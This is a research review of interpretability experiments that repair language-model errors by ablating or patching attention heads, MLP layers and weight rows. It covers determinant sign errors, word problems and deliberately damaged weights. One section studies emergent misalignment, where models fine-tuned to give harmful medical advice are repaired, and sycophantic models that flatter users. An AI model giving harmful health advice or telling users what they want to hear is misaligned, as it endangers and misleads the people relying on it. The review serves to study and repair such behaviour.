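The determinant problems follow the format of *LinAlg-Bench* (2026), a linear algebra benchmark. Sign errors caused a third of ten models' failures on its 3×3 matrices. The benchmark had too few sign errors for these experiments, so the researchers generated new problems until they had about 200 usable determinant errors per model. This took 4,050 problems for Gemma, which solved 88% of them, and 675 for Qwen, which solved 20%. Integration by parts gave fewer errors, from 36 in Qwen to 143 in Gemma.

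The researchers split the errors into a discovery batch of 504 and a held-out batch of 1,024 from new problems. They used the discovery batch to choose which layers to test, and finalized their predictions before scoring the held-out batch. This matters because a component chosen for its effect on one set of errors will usually look better on that set than on new errors.

In each test, they fed the model its own solution up to the token just before the wrong sign and changed a component's output only at that last token. They recorded the sign lead (here the wrong sign's logit minus the right sign's), which is negative when the model prefers the right sign. The test cannot detect a component's contribution to the mistake at earlier tokens.

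### Heads, layers and sets of layers

The researchers first removed attention heads one at a time, testing between 5 and 12 per model. They picked most of these heads for their estimated direct effect on the sign, either towards the mistake or against it. Next they removed single MLP layers (a layer's whole MLP block), and finally the set of up to five MLP layers they had identified on the discovery batch. As a control, they removed 40 random sets of five layers.

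The table shows the average change in the wrong sign's lead, in logits, so a negative number means the mistake weakened. "Best" is the single component whose removal weakened the mistake most. The last column gives the number of errors in which the leading sign changed after the joint removal, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

| Model and task | Errors | Best head | Best MLP layer | Identified layers together | Random sets, average | Signs changed |
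|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, determinants | 126 | −0.16 | −0.52 | −1.24 | +0.49 | 22 (5.5) |
| Llama, determinants | 192 | −0.03 | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 | 41 (11.5) |
| Mistral, determinants | 142 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.23 | 11 (4.0) |
| Phi, determinants | 150 | −0.46* | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.70 | 2 (3.4) |
| Qwen, determinants | 147 | −0.17 | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 | 24 (2.1) |
| Gemma, integration | 73 | −0.45 | −0.63 | −0.91 | +0.03 | 5 (0.6) |
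| Llama, integration | 21 | not tested | −3.46 | −7.09 | −0.29 | 1 (0.1) |
| Mistral, integration | 70 | −0.05 | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.07 | 2 (1.3) |
| Phi, integration | 77 | −0.23* | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.10 | 4 (5.0) |
| Qwen, integration | 26 | −0.12* | −0.46 | −0.98 | −0.11 | 0 (0.0) |

*From the discovery batch, which was smaller. All other figures are for held-out errors.

Head 44 in layer 77 of Qwen had the largest direct effect towards the wrong sign of any ranked head. Removing it lowered the wrong sign's average lead of 5.19 by only 0.17 and corrected none of the 147 determinant errors. Removing all the attention heads in layer 77 also corrected none.

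Agarwal and colleagues found that removing any single head reduced the wrong sign's lead by at most 0.46, and they conclude that no one head carries the wrong sign. But they tested only some of the heads, including just 12 of 5,120 in Qwen, and direct effect was a poor guide to which ones to test. The 0.46 reduction came from the Phi head with the largest direct effect in the study, and it disappeared when they repeated the experiment. Removing a Gemma head with almost no direct effect raised the wrong sign's lead by 0.51, so other heads that ranked low on direct effect may matter too.

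Single MLP layers had somewhat larger effects, though outside Llama none lowered the lead by more than 0.63 logits. Removing the identified layers together lowered it by 0.9 to 7.1 logits in Gemma, Llama and Qwen. On both tasks, the average reduction in those models was larger than for any of the 40 random sets. The random sets control for the number of layers but apparently not for depth, since they could come from anywhere in the network and most of the identified layers are near the end.

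The effect also varied a lot between errors. For 56% of Qwen's determinant errors, 47% of Llama's and 26% of Gemma's, the identified layers lowered the lead more than nearly all the random sets did. Gemma missed both thresholds set in advance, which were 30% of errors and an average reduction of 1.5.

Removing one layer had a weak effect and removing several together had a strong one, which the researchers attribute to compensation by the remaining layers. Most of this contrast could simply be small effects adding up, except in Qwen's determinant errors. There, removing each of the two strongest layers on its own lowered the lead by 0.46 and 0.42, so the single effects of five layers could add up to at most 0.46 + 4 × 0.42 = 2.14. Removing all five together lowered it by 2.52, which implies a modest interaction.

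The paper gives two descriptions of how it removed MLP layers. In one, the researchers replaced the layer's output with its average. In the other, they deleted only the part of the output that favours one sign over the other:

new output = output − (output · d) d

Here d is the direction that raises the logit for minus and lowers the logit for plus. The first description probably fits the table. Removing Llama's layer 79 lowered the determinant lead by 1.79 in the table, but by only 0.86 in a separate experiment on almost the same errors that clearly deleted just the sign part.

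### Llama, Gemma and Phi

Llama is the only model in which single layers had large effects. Its strongest layer, 79, is also its last, so no later module can compensate when it is removed. That can't fully explain the effect, because removing the last layer of Mistral or Phi did very little. Layer 79 is also unusual in that it strengthens whichever sign the model has already chosen, right or wrong, so removing it weakens correct signs too. On determinants, Qwen's layers 75 and 78 instead push towards minus even when the model is about to write plus.

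On integration by parts, Gemma's attention heads had effects comparable to those of its MLP layers. On the discovery batch, removing one head lowered the wrong sign's lead by 1.01 and removing another raised it by 1.36, so the stated limit of 0.46 does not hold there. On the held-out errors, jointly removing all the tested heads that supported the mistake lowered the lead by 0.80 and changed 5 of 73 signs. Removing the identified MLP layers lowered it by 0.91 and also changed 5 signs.

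Agarwal and colleagues still argue that the MLP layers matter more, citing a reduction of 1.73, but that figure covers only errors with a lead of at least 2, while the 0.80 for the heads covers all 73 errors. Since these heads have almost no direct effect on the sign, they probably act through later MLP layers.

Phi barely responded to any of the three removals. On determinants, removing the identified layers lowered the wrong sign's lead by less than removing random sets, which lowered it by 2.70 logits on average. One reason is that Phi's lead was larger, with a median of 17.8 logits on determinant errors in the discovery batch, compared with roughly 0.5 to 7.5 in the other models. Another is that more layers contributed to it. Fifteen MLP layers supported the wrong sign, and removing all of them lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits on average and corrected at most 4 of 61 errors. On integration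 by parts, the same kind of removal made the mistakes worse.

Changing a single layer could still flip Phi's answers if the change was large enough. Subtracting the sign part of layer 39's output 12 times, instead of deleting it once, flipped 29 of 40 integration errors. This reverses the sign part, much as Yu and colleagues reversed a head's output by multiplying it by −0.7, but far more strongly. The average shift was 31.3 logits, more than the largest lead in the batch, so it would probably have flipped almost any sign.

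### From a smaller lead to a corrected answer

Removing the identified layers produced the largest reduction in the table for Llama's integration errors, cutting the wrong sign's average lead from 14.61 to 7.52. That still left the wrong sign well ahead, and the leading sign changed in only one of 21 errors. In Mistral's determinant errors, the average lead fell by just 0.32, but the leading sign changed in 11 errors because some of the leads were small to begin with.

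The clearest single-layer repair counts come from the experiment that deleted only the sign part of a layer's output. Deleting it at the best layer in each model changed the leading sign in 13 of 204 determinant errors in Llama (6%), 6 of 215 in Gemma (3%), 1 of 143 in Qwen and 1 of 223 in Mistral. Subtracting twice the sign part raised Llama's count to 32 (16%), but this reverses the layer's contribution to the sign instead of just removing it.

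Patching one layer did little better. Replacing the output of Llama's layer 79 with its average over correct solutions changed 27 of 189 signs, but many of those changes evidently came from the mix of plus and minus signs in the correct solutions. When the average included only correct solutions with the same sign as the error, the patch corrected 8 of 189 (4%). Patching Qwen's best layer corrected 3 of 99.

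In 60 of Gemma's 126 held-out determinant errors, the wrong sign was no longer more likely than the right one when the researchers fed the solution back in, even before they removed anything. These cases had no error left to repair, but the averages still include them. A changed sign in these cases can mean going from right to wrong, so the "signs changed" column is an upper limit on the number of repairs.

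Joint removal would be close to useless as a general fix in either model, because it corrected few wrong answers and also damaged correct ones. In Mistral, it changed at most 11 of 142 wrong determinant signs to right ones and 16 of 122 right ones to wrong ones. In Gemma, the corresponding figures were 22 of 126 and 15 of 138.

A corrected sign is only one token in a solution of around 4,000 characters. The researchers scored that token, but let models finish their solutions in only a few cases. With strong interventions, those solutions often ended without a readable final answer.

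*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* takes its title from a stronger intervention, in which the researchers subtracted three times the sign part at two late layers. In every model and on both tasks, at least 70% of the clear errors formed in the last quarter of the network. But the share of wrongly written minus signs that changed in the held-out batch ranged from 4% in Phi to 93% (13 of 14) in Llama on integration by parts, so knowing where a mistake forms does little to predict how easily an experimenter can reverse it.

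Attention heads seem to matter more for a different mathematics mistake in the same Llama model. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, traced errors that appear when a word problem contains an irrelevant clause to a set of heads that attend to that clause. Some of these heads support the wrong plan for solving the problem, while others oppose it. Amplifying the opposing heads recovered 51% of the failures. Removing either group made accuracy collapse on problems that the model normally solves, so these heads are not simply faulty. Because the result concerns a set of heads, it doesn't show how often changing a single head would correct the mistake.

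### Repair with thousands of MLP rows

*RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removed individual rows from the MLP weight matrices of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These rows are much smaller units than modules, and the study removed far more of them. Each MLP block contains three weight matrices. Each row of a matrix produces one number, and removing the row sets that number to zero. Each model has about a million of these rows, so 0.3% of them is around 3,000.

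To find a set whose removal would correct a given kind of error, they trained the selection directly:

1. They collected wrong solutions and had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correct each one with as few changes as possible. They also kept some problems that the original model had solved.
2. They gave every row an on-off switch and trained the switches while the model's weights stayed fixed. The training favoured switch settings that made the corrected solutions more likely and preserved the answers that were already right.
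3. With the chosen rows off, the model wrote four new solutions to each problem. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the switches to favour right answers and sound reasoning.
4. They switched rows back on in groups wherever this did not reduce performance.

For each model, Liu and colleagues chose five recurring kinds of mistake in grade-school word problems. They used Gemini to turn an example of each into 100 problems with the same solution steps but different names, numbers and settings. They then removed the selected rows and measured accuracy on these problems. They also tested reworded versions with the same rows removed. The figures are percentages.

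| Model and kind of problem | Rows removed | Original: before | Original: after | Reworded: before | Reworded: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misleading premise | 0.32 | 2 | 93 | 28 | 42 |
| Qwen, tracking a changing state | 0.31 | 1 | 91 | 17 | 25 |
| Qwen, average without the lowest score | 0.26 | 4 | 94 | 3 | 16 |
| Qwen, adding up shrinking groups | 0.44 | 2 | 76 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen, working back from multiplied increases | 0.39 | 0 | 91 | 0 | 23 |
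| Llama, gap to a cumulative target | 0.62 | 1 | 95 | 25 | 60 |
| Llama, scale conversion | 0.74 | 36 | 92 | 35 | 53 |
| Llama, percentage risk | 0.60 | 6 | 95 | 26 | 92 |
| Llama, unit price and total cost | 0.63 | 31 | 95 | 42 | 94 |
| Llama, fees and change | 0.60 | 24 | 94 | 15 | 75 |

On the original wording, the ablations repaired a net 89% of Qwen's failures and 93% of Llama's. These rates are inflated, because the search used 80% of the problems on which accuracy was later reported. On the reworded problems, the net repair rate fell to 17% for Qwen and 65% for Llama, so Qwen's selected rows evidently depend heavily on the wording. The reworded problems were not wholly new, since each kept the numbers and answer of an original one.

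GSM8K, a public benchmark of grade-school word problems, is a better test of whether the repair works on new problems. For this test, the researchers also searched for rows using a mixed collection of errors. Removing about 1.5% of Qwen's rows raised its GSM8K accuracy from 80% to 84%, and removing 1.4% of Llama's raised it from 73% to 76%. These gains equal 20% of Qwen's previous failures and 11% of Llama's. Accuracy on the mixed collection itself had risen from 0% to 50.5% in Qwen and from 6% to 69% in Llama, so most of the apparent repair did not carry over to GSM8K.

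To check that the choice of rows mattered, Liu and colleagues started from random sets with the same number of rows in each weight matrix, and therefore in each layer. They tried ten random sets per model for each of two kinds of problem. Average accuracy was between 0% and 13.5%, and the best set reached 30%, compared with 90% to 95% for the selected rows.

The control is harder to interpret than it looks, because the researchers trained the random sets the same way as the real ones. If that training could choose rows freely, it should have found some useful ones. Removing thousands of random rows may have damaged the model so badly that it gave no correct answers to train on. The control shows that an arbitrary set of this size doesn't work, but other well-chosen sets might work as well as the real ones.

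The effect on general ability is also less certain than the headline figure suggests. The researchers report that repaired models kept 99.4% of their average score on eight other benchmarks, but they measured this after retraining the selected rows on corrected solutions. After retraining on the mixed errors, Qwen's average stayed at 66.6% and Llama's fell from 62.4% to 61.3%, including a drop from 73% to 68% on multi-step arithmetic. For ablation alone, they report only GSM8K accuracy, which none of the ten sets in the table lowered, so the effect on abilities outside mathematics is unknown.

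### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies are compatible. In most of their tests, Agarwal and colleagues removed one to five whole MLP layers at one token, chosen for how strongly they supported the written sign. Liu and colleagues removed thousands of rows throughout the solution, choosing rows whose removal produced right answers. These rows were spread through the network, with only 53% of Qwen's and 66% of Llama's in the later half.

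A whole MLP layer probably contains both rows that support the right answer and rows that support the wrong one. Removing the layer deletes both, whereas a trained selection can keep the useful rows. Pham and colleagues found a similar advantage when they dropped heads that also supported the wanted answer. The two studies also examined different errors and had no model in common. A wrong sign in a determinant may depend on different parts of a model than a misread word problem does.

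Applying the row search to sign errors would separate the effect of the unit from the effect of the task. It still would not give a single-module repair rate, because Liu and colleagues never removed one row or one MLP block alone. The closest figures for mathematics come from the sign errors, where deleting the best single MLP layer's push towards one sign corrected at most about 6% of determinant errors.

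## Harmful medical advice repaired with heads from the original model

Patching requires a correct run to copy from, and the original model can supply one when fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) has made a model worse. In August 2026, a researcher used this method to repair models that had learned to give harmful medical advice. Copying the outputs of 17 attention heads from the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into its harmful version raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36. The researcher also studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and those results at first look like strong evidence of redundancy within one layer.

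### Patching between a model and its fine-tune

The harmful versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct come from Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment, a public collection of models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Emergent misalignment means that training on one narrow kind of harmful example also makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The medical training data consist of 7,049 answers that give harmful advice on health questions (Drake and Eberstadt, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, 2026). Both models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter.

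The researcher ran the original and harmful models on the same prompt and replaced the output of a head in the harmful model with that of the same head in the original. Because the prompt is identical, any difference between the two outputs comes from the fine-tuning. The words also line up exactly, unlike in Sandoval's patches between prompt formats.

The method assumes that a given pattern of numbers means the same thing in both models. This is plausible here because the two Qwen models had the same most likely next token 83% of the time on questions unrelated to medicine.

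### The search through 1,008 units

The researcher cut each of the Qwen model's 28 MLP blocks into eight slices of 2,368 neurons, which are smaller than a module. Together with the 784 attention heads, these 224 slices made 1,008 units. The search had four steps:

1. Rank all units by how much the adapter changed their weights, and keep the top 200.
2. Patch each of these alone, and measure how far it moves the model towards the safe answer on multiple-choice medical questions. Keep only units at least three robust standard deviations above the median.
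3. Score the remaining units on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to catch patches that damage the model in general.
4. Starting with the best unit, add the others one at a time. Keep each addition only if it improves the medical score of the whole set and the science score stays above a limit.

The search stopped at 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19, and no MLP slices. A smaller set might work as well, because this greedy search takes the best available unit at each step and never tries all combinations. It would also miss any head that matters only when others are patched too, because that head would fail step 2. Similarly, GPT-2 small's backup heads look unimportant in single ablations.

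Step 1 is inconsistent with the researcher's description of the models, in which the adapter changed only the output weights of MLP blocks. In that case, every head would have a weight change of zero and rank below every slice the adapter changed, but the final set contains only heads. Either the adapter also changed attention weights, as a common recipe for these models does, or the search didn't work as described.

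### How many answers became safe

The models answered 36 new medical questions under seven conditions. Another language model rated the answers in shuffled order, with the conditions hidden.

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads patched | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
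| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| One learned feature removed | 1 | 4 | 31 |

The patch repaired a net 24 of the 33 answers that had not been safe (73%). For example, the patched model recommended a dose based on a child's weight where the harmful model had given a flat 500 mg. In total, 27 of the patched model's 36 answers were safe (75%). With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 86%, so the patched model may be as safe as the original or clearly worse. Showing the model three safe answers was much simpler and worked nearly as often, but it left nine unsafe answers.

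As a control, the researcher patched 17 randomly chosen units. On the multiple-choice questions, patching the selected heads moved the margin towards the safe answer by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for the random units. Some advantage was guaranteed, because the search had chosen the heads for their effect on this kind of score. The researcher doesn't report matching the random units to the heads by layer or type. The blind comparison didn't include the random units, so we don't know how many answers a random patch would have made safe.

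The selected heads also raised the margin on the science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units. Accuracy stayed at 100%, but a purely medical repair should not have changed the margin on science questions. Perhaps the original model is more confident, and its heads restore some of that confidence on any multiple-choice question. If this also accounts for 4.3 of the 8.0 logits on the medical questions, only 3.7 are specific to medicine. The researcher couldn't separate the two effects and therefore relied on the written answers.

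The experiment does not show how often patching a single module repairs the model's behaviour. The researcher patched individual units during the search but measured the effect only in logits, and did not report how many written answers any one head made safe.

### Llama and a smaller Qwen model

On Llama, the search at first kept only five units and barely changed the answers, because the limit on the science score, tuned on Qwen, was too strict. After trying 13 settings on Llama, the researcher found a set of 14 units that raised the number of safe answers from 3 of 30 to 19, a net repair of 59% of the 27 failures. The original Llama gave 24 safe answers. On the same 30 questions, the patched Qwen gave 25 safe answers and the original Qwen 22. The patch is unlikely to have made Qwen safer than the original, so this difference suggests how much chance affects the counts.

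Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used better controls in a study of a smaller model, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. For each fine-tuned model, they patched 368 heads one at a time into the original model and measured how far each head moved the original's residual stream in a direction associated with misaligned answers. They then replaced the outputs of the top five heads in the fine-tuned model with the original model's outputs. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the top five. The table gives the percentage of answers that were coherent but misaligned, out of 144 per condition.

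| Training data | Fine-tune | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Replacing five heads with those from the original model removed about three-quarters of the misalignment from the financial and sports models, but only 41% from the medical one. Replacing random heads in the same layers produced a third of that medical improvement, an effect the August experiment did not rule out. The 144 answers came from only nine prompts, so they are not independent tests.

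Three heads (18.3, 21.1 and 21.4) were among the top five in all three fine-tunes. In the sports model, all five were in layers 18 and 21. Heads that matter for the same behaviour can evidently cluster in a layer, although Haseeb and Tahir did not test whether these heads substitute for one another. They also scored individual heads only by their effect on the residual stream, so this study gives no single-head repair rate for answers either.

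### Sycophancy and the layer-18 MLP

The sycophancy experiments used an ordinary chat model with no harmful fine-tuning. It preferred the sycophantic answer on 97% of about 150 two-choice questions. The researcher damaged parts of the model and compared how far this rate fell with how far accuracy fell on matched science questions, both in percentage points.

| Intervention | Fall in sycophancy | Fall in science control |
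|---|---|---|
| Whole of layer 19 compressed | 42 | 17 |
| Layer-18 MLP block compressed | 53 | 25 |
| One head of layer 19, or one slice of the layer-18 MLP | at most 3 | not reported |
| 12 selected units zeroed | 19 | 3 |

Compressing the layer-18 MLP block reduced sycophancy from 97% to 44%, but none of its eight slices changed the score by more than 3 points individually. One explanation is that the slices are redundant, so the other seven sustain the behaviour when one is gone.

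However, the interventions are too different to establish this. Compression here means storing each weight in 2 bits, which allows only four values. In *linear probes tell you where quantization will hurt*, an earlier post by the same researcher, the four values are evenly spaced between the smallest and largest weight in each column. If a column's weights run from −1 to 1, the allowed values are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1, so a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.33. The compressed block produces a badly distorted output that can disrupt every later layer, whereas zeroing a slice only removes what the slice contributed. The researcher zeroed the 12 selected units but doesn't say which method produced the 3-point figure for single slices.

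The control weakens the contrast further. Compression lowered the score on the science questions by 25 points, so only 28 of the 53 points are specific to sycophancy. Eight slices at up to 3 points each could add up to 24, nearly the same amount. In layer 19, 28 heads at up to 3 points each could add up to 84, more than enough to account for the layer's effect. These sums are rough, because percentages of answers don't add as logits do, and a difference of 3 points is only four or five questions.

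The final score of 44% is also close to the 50% expected from random guessing on two-choice questions, so the compressed model may have lost the ability to tell the two answers apart rather than a specific tendency to flatter. A much better test of redundancy would be to zero the whole block and each of its slices in turn, and compare the margins.

The set of 12 units contained nine heads in layers 10 to 16 and three MLP slices. Zeroing all 12 lowered sycophancy to 78%, about a fifth of the way to zero, and had little effect on the other two tracked traits. The three units with the highest individual scores were all heads in layer 0. Removing them left science accuracy intact but cut the model's agreeableness score from 99% to between 51% and 82%, so the search rejected them.

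A set of 17 units chosen to jointly reduce sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness also had the side effect of raising the model's psychopathy score from 9% to 35% and its narcissism score from 20% to 36%. The scores are based on choices between two printed answers, and the researcher did not check whether the model's free writing changed in the same way.

### Whether the safe behaviour was still there

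The researcher guesses that the medical repair worked because fine-tuning had overridden the safe behaviour without removing it. A LoRA adapter doesn't change the original weights, so restoring a few heads could be enough to bring the safe behaviour back. This guess is supported by the finding that the units the adapter changed most were not the ones that affected behaviour (a rank correlation of −0.167).

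The patch can't confirm the researcher's guess, because it brings in safe signals from the original model and would work just as well if fine-tuning had erased the safe behaviour from those 17 heads. Zeroing the heads is a fairer test, since any safe behaviour that returns must come from the fine-tuned model itself. Haseeb and Tahir zeroed heads and measured the effect on the model's preference between answers in ten prewritten pairs. Zeroing the top five heads removed 23% of the preference for misaligned answers that fine-tuning had added in the medical model, 50% in the financial model and 38% in the sports model. Zeroing a random set had almost no effect. These results partly support the researcher's guess, but they measure preference between fixed answers, not what the model writes.

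Other evidence suggests that safe behaviour is easy to recover. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes restoring a misaligned model with further training on a few hundred harmless examples. But fine-tuning may weaken the mechanisms that produce safe behaviour as well as override them. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines features in GPT-4o that became less active after training on bad advice. As the title indicates, some of these features normally suppress misalignment.

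The researcher also argued that the harmful behaviour is easy to remove but hard to install. Adding a "bad advice" direction to the original Qwen model cut its average margin for the safe multiple-choice answer from 25.1 to −0.2, yet 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe and only 2 were unsafe. With a random direction of the same size, 12 answers were safe and 1 was unsafe. Drake and Eberstadt had somewhat more success in Qwen2.5-32B, where a transplanted direction made 2.83% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

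Two results would have changed the researcher's mind: installing the behaviour by patching in the reverse direction, and repairing a model whose weights had all been retrained just as easily. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, found results close to both. They patched the keys and values, which are the numbers that attention heads store at each token and use when processing later tokens. Their patch covered every layer at once and was far larger than a single module.

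The medical fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. Patching its keys and values into the original model raised misalignment there from 0% to 4.8%, so a broad enough patch can install the behaviour. In models with all weights retrained, patching in the original's keys and values for the prompt cut misalignment from 5–8% to at most 2%. Easy repair therefore doesn't seem to depend on LoRA's frozen weights. The low starting rates make both comparisons fairly imprecise, and neither tests the same 17 heads.

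### Copying weights instead of outputs

A head's output can change even if its weights don't, because changes in earlier modules can alter its input. A successful patch therefore shows where a harmful signal passes, which may not be where training created it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, addressed this by copying weights instead of outputs between models. Using pairs of original and instruction-tuned Llama models, they copied the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron at a time from the tuned model into the original. They scored each copy by fractional recovery, measured with the similarity between the model's internal state and a direction associated with following an instruction, instead of with the margin.

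On the task of writing in capital letters, copying outputs identified mainly heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified neurons in the early layers. Ablating a few middle-layer heads severely damaged performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads gather and route a signal that the neurons create. No single neuron accounted for the behaviour, and performance collapsed abruptly once the researchers ablated enough of them together.

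This could also explain the low correlation between weight changes and behaviour in the medical experiment. Fine-tuning may have changed MLP blocks earlier in the network so that they write a harmful signal, which the 17 heads then pass on. In that case, the fine-tuning did create something new.

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) found that newly trained facts can also reach the output by more than one route. They used fine-tuned weights at some token positions and original weights at the rest. Models retrieved facts about invented films partly while processing the actor's name and partly at the last token before the answer. One route was enough in some cases, but others needed both.

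The August patch replaces the heads' outputs while the model runs, so it requires both models to run side by side. The researcher hoped to make the repair permanent by writing it into the fine-tuned model's weights but had not done so. Copying the weights of the 17 heads might achieve little. If the adapter really changed only MLP weights, copying would have no effect, because the heads' weights would already be the same in both models.

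Existing methods for repairing weights make broader changes. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges the layers that have become less safe with those of a safety-trained model, and *NLSR* (2024) copies in groups of neurons that are important for safety. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes writing the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights.

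## Weights damaged on purpose, in one place or several

In the experiments so far, nobody knew beforehand which parts of the model caused the mistake. A researcher who damages a working model on purpose knows where the fault is and can compare any repair with the original weights.

In most of these repairs, the experimenters edited the weights themselves, often just a few rows or columns of a matrix, whereas the earlier repairs changed a module's output while the model ran. The rest of the module keeps working, and the edit applies to every later prompt.

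### Eight rows of noise

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, damaged the MLP block in layer 30 of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 64 layers. They replaced eight neighbouring rows of the block's output matrix with random noise 200 times as large as the matrix's normal spread. Each row of this matrix produces one of the numbers that the block adds to the residual stream.

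They then gave the undamaged model access to the damaged copy's weights, told it only that some values were corrupt, and let it write code to fix them without any training. The code divided the largest weight in each output matrix it examined by the median weight. This ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. To repair the damage, the model capped weights at 15 times their matrix's median. It applied this cap to the damaged matrix and, unnecessarily, to 19 undamaged matrices in the first 11 layers.

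Fan and colleagues tested the parts of this repair separately on 200 new mathematics problems:

| Version of the model | Problems solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 117 | 58.5% |
| Damaged | 0 | 0% |
| All 20 matrices capped | 66 | 33.0% |
| Only the damaged matrix capped | 110 | 55.0% |
| Only the other 19 capped | 1 | 0.5% |

The change to one matrix accounts for the whole repair, and the 19 unnecessary changes lowered the score by 22 percentage points. With only that matrix changed, the model solved 95 (81%) of the 117 problems that the undamaged model solved. It also solved 15 that the undamaged model failed, for a total of 110. Answers vary somewhat between runs even with the same weights, so the gap between 110 and 117 could be chance.

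The cap reduced the size of the noise but did not restore the original rows. The rows' norm, a measure of their overall size, was 3.85 originally, 825 after the damage and 39.7 after the repair. No weight returned to its original value, and the cosine similarity between the repaired and original rows was 0.002, which means they were unrelated.

A preliminary test suggests why this was enough. On 24 easier problems, noise a tenth as strong left accuracy at about 70%, the same as in the undamaged model. Noise of that strength would give the rows a norm of about 83, twice that of the repaired rows. The model evidently still works with random values in these rows as long as they are not too large, so it may hardly depend on what the rows originally computed. Setting the rows to zero would test this directly.

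These figures also show that closeness to the original weights is a poor measure of whether a repair has restored a mechanism. The cap removed 95% of the damaged rows' distance from the originals. Setting the rows to zero would have brought them ten times closer than the cap did, without restoring anything they used to compute.

### Three faults at once

Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, planted three faults together in each of five small models. They corrupted one attention head, multiplied the MLP output matrices of two layers by roughly 2.5 to 3.2, and added a strong unwanted signal to 64 columns of MLP weights. Doing this three times per model with different random choices gave 15 cases. The models then had to complete sentences with an adjective such as "hot" or "cold".

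Each fault had its own repair, and the researchers tried every combination. The table gives the percentage of correct completions.

| Repaired | BERT | PubMedBERT | Pythia-70M | SmolLM2-135M | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 67.7 | 46.4 | 24.9 |
| Columns | 11.5 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 69.3 | 49.5 | 27.3 |
| Head | 32.3 | 15.6 | 2.1 | 61.5 | 49.0 | 32.1 |
| Scale | 37.5 | 38.0 | 6.8 | 68.2 | 80.7 | 46.2 |
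| Head and columns | 41.1 | 21.4 | 4.7 | 64.6 | 53.6 | 37.1 |
| Scale and columns | 41.7 | 47.4 | 2.1 | 75.0 | 80.7 | 49.4 |
| Head and scale | 62.5 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 72.4 | 81.8 | 64.4 |
| All three | 65.1 | 72.4 | 63.5 | 74.5 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Undamaged model | 65.6 | 71.9 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 76.6 | 71.9 |

Repairing all three faults brought the mean almost back to normal. Repairing only the head closed 15% of the gap between the damaged and undamaged means, and repairing only the scale, which changes two MLP blocks, closed 45%. Two other methods, a fixed rule and a search with five attempts, could edit only MLP columns and left the mean at 25.3%.

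Made separately, the three repairs gained 2.4, 7.2 and 21.3 points, a total of 30.9. Made together, they gained 46.3. The extra 15.4 points come from interaction between the repairs, mostly between those to the head and the scale. Repairing the columns gained 2.4 points on its own but 6.8 once the other two faults were fixed. This would be expected if a single remaining fault often spoils an answer.

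The means average over large differences between models. In Pythia, no single repair raised accuracy above 7%, but all three together raised it to 63.5%. In Qwen, repairing the scale alone was enough, so the other two faults evidently did little harm.

In Pythia, each repair failed on its own and the joint repair worked. Redundancy would produce the same pattern, but here the three faults were unrelated. We therefore can't tell from a low single-module repair rate whether a failure has several different causes or several copies of one cause.

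Aluguvelly (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, found a similar case in a model that answers questions about photographs. The faults included rescaled rows in one matrix and noise in another. After a repair that corrected only the rescaled rows, the model still answered just 53 of 96 questions correctly. A repair that also removed the noise brought the score to 73, about the same as the undamaged model's 72. Correctly repairing one fault can leave the score unchanged, either because another fault hides the improvement or because the repaired fault did little harm.

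### One deleted weight

Deleting a single weight can also wreck a language model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that some models have a few such "super weights" in MLP output matrices, usually in early layers. Each helps to produce one enormous value in the residual stream. When they deleted Llama-7B's super weight but restored the enormous value, they recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in other ways.

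OLMo-1B, a small open model, has two super weights in the same row of one matrix. When an independent researcher deleted one, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between) rose from 17.4 to 2,884. Asked to complete a sentence about where Tokyo is, the model placed it in the ocean and then repeated itself. The other super weight evidently could not make up for the loss, although it was in the same row.

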